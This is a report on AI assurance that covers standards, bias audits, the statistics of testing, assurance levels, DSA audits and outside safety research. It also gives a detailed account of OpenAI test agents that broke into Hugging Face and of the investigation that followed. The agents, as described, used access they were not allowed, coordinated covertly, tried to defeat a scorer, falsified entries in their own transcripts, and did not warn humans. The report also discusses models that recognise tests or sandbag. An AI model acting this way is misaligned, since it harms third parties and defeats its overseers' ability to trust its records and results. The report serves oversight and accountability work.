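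Among the standards for the system itself, the one on risk management went out for comment in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' catalogue gives publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and May 2027 for the logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists drafts on transparency, human oversight and the evaluation of computer vision. A standard can specify how to measure accuracy without setting a minimum, so some providers may still have to choose their own pass marks.

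After a standard is published, the Commission must review whether it accurately reflects the Act before citing it, which gives it legal effect, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That took three months for EN 18286. At that speed, a logging standard published at the end of May 2027 would get its legal effect around the end of August, three months before the requirements for stand-alone systems apply. The standards bodies are already late, though accounts of their extended deadline differ. European Parliament Research gives August 2025, but a Council of the EU presentation gives August 2026, which is more plausible for an extension granted in the second quarter of 2025.

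The people who draft EU standards for AI will largely decide what counts as adequate testing in Europe. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about the drafting, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### New York City's bias audits

New York City regulated automated hiring and promotion tools without waiting for a technical standard. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

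The audit centres on the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 35% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

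The ratio takes no account of qualifications, so a tool that picks people at random would score close to a perfect 1. It also doesn't reflect sample size. Selecting 7 of 20 women and 10 of 20 men gives 0.70, as does selecting 700 of 2,000 women and 1,000 of 2,000 men, but only the first gap could easily be due to chance. And when a tool accepts nearly everybody, the ratio can make a large difference in rejection rates look trivial. Acceptance rates of 96% and 99% give a ratio of 0.97, but members of the first group are four times as likely to be rejected.

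The city requires ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but not for age or disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list demographic coverage and unreliable data among the problems they had while building software to automate these audits. Their company sells auditing services, but the gaps are easy to verify from the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

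#### Who complied

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18, or just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is exempt, or uses no tool at all. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues did find reported ratios above 0.80, possibly because employers with worse results used this discretion to decide that the law did not apply to them, or stopped using the tool.

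The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). State auditors re-examined 32 companies that the city agency had reviewed and identified 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary (republished by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). These cases matter most, and complaints are unlikely to reveal them because applicants seldom complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

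Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Lawyers have since told employers to expect stricter enforcement, but it is unclear how much has changed in practice. Experience with the law suggests that a regulator needs its own way to find out who uses a tool, such as a compulsory register, before the content of the audits matters much.

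### What a clean test proves

An impact ratio describes a common outcome, but safety tests often look for failures so rare that the tester sees none, and it is easy to read too much into a clean result. After $n$ independent, representative trials without a failure, the true failure rate $p$ can still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, so the number of trials limits how low a failure rate a developer can claim.

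| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If a developer claims fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 after 300 trials with no failures, the claimed failure rate is about a hundred times lower than the trials support. One failure in $n$ trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

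Somebody has to judge each answer too. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Most testers therefore use another AI model as the judge, and its mistakes weaken the result. A judge that detects 80% of failures raises the bound from $3/n$ to $3/(0.8n)$, so the tester needs a quarter more trials to support the same claim. The assessor should have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including those that found no failure.

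The formula also holds only if the trials are independent. A tester may learn little more from three hundred rewordings of ten questions than from the ten questions themselves. In the worst case the rewordings count as only ten trials, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

If a developer repeats the whole test on many versions of a system, one may pass by chance. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 63%. A report on that version alone would look excellent. The assessor therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tried, and should run the final test on new questions.

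Finally, an average is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker, who will look for the worst input and use it repeatedly. A sentence that switches off a model's safeguards every time may never turn up in a million ordinary conversations. Adversarial testers can prove that such a sentence exists by finding one. If they don't find one, they can report only how many people searched, with what skills, for how long and with what access.

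### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A boiler does, but a language model may notice clues, such as an invented company or an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials are informative, and the bound becomes

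$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

If the model recognises 90% of 300 tests as tests, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and finding no failures in those 30 is compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. If it recognises every test, the assessor learns nothing about its behaviour in use, however many tests there are. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any test. The most dangerous scenarios, such as asking an AI to guard the password to its own monitoring system, are probably the easiest to recognise because real users rarely present them.

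Nobody can measure $r$ directly. An assessor can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The effect may sometimes be small, as it was on average in Transluce's experiment with different kinds of questioner. But an assessor who relies on the model's answers alone can't easily tell whether it is small in a particular case.

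Models can also deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Because a low score is the reassuring result in these tests, the assessor needs deeper access to detect a hidden ability.

The best defence is probably to make tests out of real work. An assessor can remove personal details from tasks that users gave the model and replay them, then compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in monitored use after release. Brundage and colleagues add that developers should promise not to view, keep or train on an assessor's questions without permission. Assessors can also plant distinctive strings in their test sets to detect later whether a model was trained on those sets.

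### Assurance levels

Readers can't tell from a one-line verdict how much confidence the work supports, so the assessor should state that too. Financial auditors have standard wording for two levels of confidence. They report that they noticed nothing wrong after a limited engagement, and give "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are right after a fuller one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

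| Level | Typical work | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with black-box access to several versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, staff interviews and repeats of some internal tests | Negligence and selective reporting of results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
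| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including inspections of computer hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden projects | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

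Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very rough. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 possible in early 2027 at the earliest. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would be close to AAL-1, with access to some of the internal documents that belong to AAL-2.

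The most useful part of the proposal is the column on what an audit can miss. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, and some professions wouldn't call the result an audit. A customer who knows this can decide whether that trust is justified.

People may mistake an audit's assurance level for a grade. An AAL-3 audit can conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, but the company could still advertise that it was "audited to AAL-3". The report should therefore print the level and the conclusion together. Each level also combines length, access and independence, so an audit with two weeks of white-box access fits none of them. In such a case, it is better to describe the audit than to assign it a level.

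### What happened when auditors graded large platforms

The annual audits of large online platforms and search engines under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already use graded opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". The detailed rules, which EurLexa reproduces, require a "reasonable level of assurance" for a positive opinion. An opinion is "positive with comments" when the platform complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's own benchmarks. If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

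In the second round of audits, published in late 2025, 79% of opinions were positive, up from 72% a year earlier, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), however, counts 19 platforms with a negative overall opinion and only two without one, Stripchat and Snapchat. The two counts can both be right because one negative conclusion about a single obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative.

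KPMG's figures are weak evidence of the steady improvement it reports. The shares for each year add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out the obligations that auditors declined to judge. An obligation that received a negative opinion one year would then drop out of the next year's figures if the auditor gave no opinion on it.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed how the first 19 DSA audits dealt with the platforms' duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Only FTI Consulting, the auditor of X (formerly Twitter), gave any negative opinions on that duty. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the following year. BDO gave no opinion on the obligations for which the European Commission was investigating X. Changing auditors is legal and some audit regimes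 require it, so the switch doesn't prove a bad motive, but it does show how little a critical auditor can do under these rules.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. For the same reason, auditors gave no opinion on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) counters that the Act contains no such exception, and that an audit is especially valuable where a regulator already suspects a violation. This is persuasive, particularly since EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor who worries about missing evidence can say so in the report and still give an opinion on the evidence it has.

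Holznagel's other criticisms concern criteria and testing, and they apply directly to AI. For Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. For instance, Meta defined the "timely" handling of certain complaints as 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta ruled out giving opinions on how to interpret the law. A platform that defines the vague words in its obligations partly sets the criteria for its own audit.

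The tests also appear to have been thin. EY describes inspecting one submission and its receipt to check that Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not preserve users' choice to switch off personalised recommendations. Anyone with a phone could check this, but the auditor didn't mention the problem. For YouTube, EY expressly gave no opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms, partly because algorithms may not work as intended, although that possibility is a reason to test them.

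Auditing was hard because the risks varied widely and no settled benchmarks existed. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025), in a comparison of possible audit methods, note that the risks range from illegal content to gender-based violence. Most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, but not whether its conclusions were right. FTI went further. For example, it applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions, which made the vague duty to write clearly measurable. X may also have complied less than other platforms, so FTI's severity may account for only part of the difference.

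The audits made some information public for the first time, including the platforms' internal definitions. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) treats them as part of a longer effort to verify data that platforms previously reported about themselves. The new disclosures are a modest benefit, and lawmakers who write equally vague duties into an AI law should not expect much more from its first audits.

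### What a report should disclose

Some US laws and bills prescribe the contents of an audit report. Whether or not a law applies, a reader needs at least the following to judge how much a conclusion is worth:

- **Scope.** The report should name the exact model version, settings and safeguards that the assessor tested, the dates, and any risks it left out and why.
- **Refused access.** The assessor should list what it asked for and didn't get, and explain which conclusions this weakens.
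- **Methods.** Readers need the number of trials, how the assessor chose them, who or what judged the answers, and how many versions and attempts came before the final result.
- **Conflicts.** These include who paid, who supplied the computing power, and any past or expected work for the developer.
- **Redactions.** Each gap should carry a reason, such as "security", and the report should name who made the decision.

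If a company won't let a financial auditor see important records, the auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similarly unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses access without an adequate reason. Otherwise a developer with something to hide would get a better result by refusing than by cooperating.

The developer should see a draft, because assessors make factual mistakes and may misread internal documents. But it should comment in writing, at a fixed point, and the assessor should include the comments and its replies with the final report so that readers can see what the developer disputed.

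Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and responsible executives, and in some cases to regulators. It would be wrong to rely on executives alone, since they may have made the decision that the audit criticises. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that it is fair. That confirmation matters if the company writes the summary.

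A regulator should get the full text as well. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove sensitive passages from the public version, but must send the complete report to the authorities with its reasons for the cuts.

### How long a result holds

Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a notified body's certificate is valid for at most four years for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and at most five years for AI in regulated products. The body can renew it after a reassessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. New York's bias audits expire after one year.

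These periods suit an organisation's procedures, which change slowly. They are far too long for a model's test results unless something else ends the certificate early. In the AI Act, a "substantial modification" does this. It is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, and it requires a new conformity assessment.

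A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in advance. If the maker of a hiring tool plans to retrain it every three months on new applications, the maker can describe this plan in the technical documentation for the first assessment, along with the limits that each new version must meet. Retraining within the plan then doesn't count as a substantial modification. This is sensible if the limits are strict and somebody checks them, but a vague plan could allow almost any change without a new assessment.

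For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues use the term "live certification" for their plan to let results expire when conditions change. They would review governance once or twice a year, hold extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to require reassessment. The following is a reasonable starting point:

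| Change | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| New underlying model, or further training outside the agreed plan | All tests of behaviour |
| New tool or permission, such as access to email or payments | Tasks that use it, and attacks that it makes possible |
| Different filter, safety instruction or rule for routing requests between models | Tests of misuse, plus a sample of ordinary use |
| New purpose or group of users | The criteria themselves, then tests on representative cases |
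| Serious incident, or a newly published method of attack | The safeguard that failed or may be vulnerable |
| Corrected spelling or a new screen layout | Usually nothing beyond a record of the change |

The assessor and developer should agree before the first test on which changes to the system will trigger a review. A developer that decides this afterwards has a reason to judge its changes minor. Small changes can also add up, so the assessor should rerun a fixed set of tests at regular intervals even if no single change has triggered a review.

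### Signs that an assessment is weak

A reader who has only the published report can still look for these warning signs:

- The certificate covers a management system, but the company's advertising implies that it covers a product.
- The report doesn't identify the model version, or customers now use a different one.
- The developer wrote the criteria or defined their vaguest terms, and the assessor did not question them.
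- The assessor chose the pass mark after seeing the results.
- The report claims a very low failure rate but gives no number of trials, or the number is well below three divided by the claimed rate.
- The questions are variations on a few examples, or come from a public test on which the model may have trained.
- The assessor did not consider whether the model recognised the tests.
- An AI model judged the answers and nobody checked its judgements.
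- The assessor gives no opinion on the most controversial issue, or the developer replaced its previous assessor after a critical report.
- The report lists no refused requests and doesn't state that the developer granted them all.
- Nobody outside the company has seen the full version.
- The result has no expiry date and no list of changes that would end it.

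## An investigation on the developer's terms: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, and disclosed this the next day.

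No law gave outsiders a right to investigate. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger California's reporting duty, which covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. The two groups could negotiate the terms or decline, but they could not force OpenAI to agree to anything.

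### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the investigation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

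The agreement listed seven questions:

- which models took part
- what prompts and instructions the agents received
- what the agents did, and in what order
- what reasoning they gave, and how it changed
- whether they actively concealed their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the benchmark, the set of hacking tasks they were attempting, contributed to the misbehaviour

Six of these questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the last question, whose answer could shift some blame from its models to the benchmark. The benchmark did contribute, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way.

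Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. This left out the agents' unauthorised communication during training, which began in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

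The three spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request records, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. Restricting the model this way may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out rerunning the agents with one condition changed, which is one of the best ways to find out why they acted as they did.

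OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms in general, and kept the right to redact any other non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version of the report had more than 100. It also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust them on this, though the investigators were free to flag any important cut.

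OpenAI's comments on the drafts are harder to assess. The investigators changed structure, emphasis and tone in response. They are admirably candid that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that not wanting to deter future invitations affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but outsiders cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

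### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators relied mainly on transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and on the contents of a message board the agents had improvised. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and a full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. The investigators therefore warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back.

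On the second visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and found that the transcripts they had covered only a minority of the attack. After they said so in their next draft, OpenAI ran a larger check, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the attack, and invited the investigators back again. This time it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that used the board. Some overlapped with the earlier set.

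The investigators then took 100 random messages and matched 99 to an agent in their collection of about 1,300 transcripts. With one miss in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support their estimate of "well over 95%". Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

The investigators discovered only on their third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained such entries, all of them apparently small tests. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have omitted this. The investigators had no legal power, but they could write that the evidence was incomplete, which probably helped persuade OpenAI to supply more.

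### An OpenAI model reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and about 65 working years for all 1,300. So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, points out the paradox that investigating powerful AI may require relying on AI.

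Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying, but they could not rule it out. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis this way and could check only part of it by hand.

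Having an unrelated model read a random sample of the same transcripts would be a useful safeguard. OpenAI could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, so the records would not have to leave the company.

The investigation also had gaps unrelated to Sol. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from that period. They found no agent that had successfully erased its past records, but could not rule this out. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, although OpenAI had commented on several drafts of theirs.

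### What the public learned

Both reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI had already revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The investigators added that about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

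Press accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers, and OpenAI's report also suggests that the agents went to Hugging Face partly for solutions to their tasks. But the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make it accept those answers as legitimate, though OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

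Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive. The investigators also searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. They found three to six that briefly considered it, but none that did.

OpenAI's report covers the subjects that were off limits to the investigators, including missed warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. These facts reflect badly on OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing them. OpenAI had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to check this part of the report.

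In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's report showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture, and he finds the outside report far more revealing. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI for how its staff responded.

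### Was it independent?

Critics said the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the investigators, the questions and the dates, supplied the evidence and computing resources, and could cut text from the report. It could also decline to invite the investigators back. The critics thought OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. Some thought METR and Redwood should have withdrawn when they learned that agents had been coordinating before the main period under review. Others wanted a neutral body with the powers of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

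In their report, the investigators say that bringing in outsiders while a company's own inquiry is still under way is very valuable, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and list what they were not allowed to examine.

The investigation can fairly be judged against METR's own proposal, published on 28 July, the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead or thoroughly review investigations of the most serious incidents. The researchers should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest inquiries, they would also remove parts of the training data to see what changed. At OpenAI, the investigators got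 the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. They could not run the main model or search the training data, so they could not establish the root cause.

METR had also accepted that a full investigation might take months and that a narrower one could publish basic facts sooner. Given that, taking part was the right decision, because a refusal would have left the public with only OpenAI's account and the one Hugging Face compiled from its own systems, which could not show the agents' reasoning. But the critics are right about the label, because although the investigators reached their own conclusions, OpenAI controlled what they could examine and much of what they could publish.

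Cooperation did lead to some further access. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. The testing covered part of what the July agreement had excluded, but access was again at OpenAI's discretion.

### What a legal procedure would have required

An incident investigation reconstructs an event, whereas a conformity assessment compares something with requirements set beforehand. None of the seven questions had a pass mark, so OpenAI cannot cite the answers as evidence that its systems meet a standard. Fixing the questions in advance is good practice in an audit, but it hampers an investigation, where investigators often learn what to ask next from their first discoveries.

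Pre-release evaluation and incident investigation may also need different people. METR had published its own pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, so it was partly investigating a model it had already assessed. There is no sign that this influenced the findings, but an investigator should not have to judge whether its own earlier tests missed something. In American aviation, one agency certifies aircraft and a separate one investigates crashes.

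None of the procedures in the table would have replaced the investigation. The Illinois audits start in 2028, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and notified bodies do not assess research models. The comparison shows which terms a developer could no longer set alone under these procedures. For the FRONTIER Act, the comparison uses the IVO's assessment of risk rather than the compliance audit.

| | OpenAI's agreement | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act | Notified-body procedure |
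|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | OpenAI invited METR and Redwood | The developer chooses a competent auditor, without official approval | The developer chooses a federally licensed IVO | The provider usually chooses a state-designated body; the Commission assigns one for some systems |
| Payment | No fee; about $400,000 in credits | The developer hires the auditor; no financial interests in each other and no fee tied to the result | The developer retains the IVO, which must be independent of the AI industry | The provider pays the body |
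| Scope | Seven questions and a period that OpenAI defined | Compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, plus internal controls | Whether safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate, including for internal models | Whether the quality management system and the AI system meet the AI Act's requirements |
| Access | Records on request and staff interviews; no use of the main model | All materials reasonably necessary; no mention of staff or models | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Documentation and relevant datasets; the trained model only as a last resort |
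| Publication | The investigators publish; OpenAI may redact any non-public information beyond the general terms | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and must justify the cuts | The government gets the report when the developer does; the public gets a redacted copy | No duty to publish the report |

METR's refusal of a fee is stricter than any of the three procedures on payment. The free credits are a weaker point. METR could probably have paid for them, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even if it had paid, OpenAI would still have controlled how quickly the investigators could use its model, a limit it raised tenfold between the first visit and the last.

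A legal procedure would have made the most difference to the investigation's scope. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could not have stopped an IVO from assessing its safeguards against catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor would have to examine whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, which is directly relevant to why nobody stopped the evaluation in June. But if OpenAI promised little in its framework about isolating agents during tests, the same auditor might still find that the company had substantially complied.

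The legal procedures are better only in some respects. The Illinois act does not expressly guarantee the staff interviews that OpenAI allowed, and a notified body's report might never be made public. An IVO would have a right to access systems, but the bill does not explicitly require a developer to keep a dangerous model available for examination after an incident. A law on incident investigations should require the developer to preserve the model securely and let investigators run it under supervision.

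OpenAI also had no duty to answer the investigators' findings. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to respond to an IVO's recommended corrections, and the IVO would comment on the response. The agreement put remedies out of scope, so METR and Redwood could not formally assess OpenAI's plan.

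## Researchers who assess without being commissioned

METR and Redwood had to negotiate with OpenAI because the evidence was inside the company. Researchers who test a product already on sale don't need to negotiate. They choose their own questions and can look for faults that certification criteria don't cover.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A certifier that measured average accuracy on the usual test photographs, which mostly showed lighter-skinned people, could have passed all three.

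Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the first study did not cover, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos, also not covered, misclassified 22.5%. Five companies are a small sample, but the comparison is unusually good evidence that publishing a fault leads companies to fix it.

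The artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film scenes. Midjourney reacted by repeatedly suspending Southen's account without warning or explanation, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Southen co-wrote. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over similar images.

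### What stands in the way

The first obstacle is the terms of service that every user accepts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The terms were aimed at criminals but made no clear exception for research. Midjourney used the bluntest language, telling users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

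Developers more often enforce their terms by suspending accounts. The paper reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withholds most details to protect the researchers. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and some companies also block their payment cards and email addresses. Some researchers respond by choosing milder subjects, such as text rather than images. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it cannot show how common the problem is, and it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

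The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is one of two laws that create most of the legal risk in the United States. It lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorisation merely by using information they are entitled to see for an improper purpose. A researcher who asks an AI system awkward questions through their own account therefore has a good defence. Someone who opens another account after a ban is in a weaker position, because a court may treat the ban as a withdrawal of authorisation.

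Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But companies can still sue, and a test for racial bias may not qualify as security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

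The other law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024, mainly because their difficulties seemed to come from companies' control over accounts rather than from Section 1201. The exemptions granted in that round, including one for security research, last until October 2027.

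A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access when the intruder gets past a security measure, and national laws can go further. Sending unusual prompts to a public chatbot seems unlikely to qualify, but an attack on the server behind it easily could.

Cost depends heavily on the research question. Running 3,000 trials costs $30 if each is a short prompt costing one cent, but $15,000 if each is a long task for an AI agent costing $5. Developers' access programmes can help, but Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that some never notify rejected applicants, and that researchers with contacts at OpenAI seem to get accepted more easily.

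Finally, a developer may change or retire a model before anyone can repeat the test. If the developer does this to fix the fault, outsiders can't check either the original finding or the repair. Researchers should at least save the exact version, settings, dates and full transcripts. They can avoid the problem by studying models with downloadable weights, which they can also test on their own computers without risking a suspended account. This partly explains why so much research has used Meta's Llama models. But researchers may then learn most about the models that are easiest to study, rather than those that most people use.

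### The safe-harbour proposal

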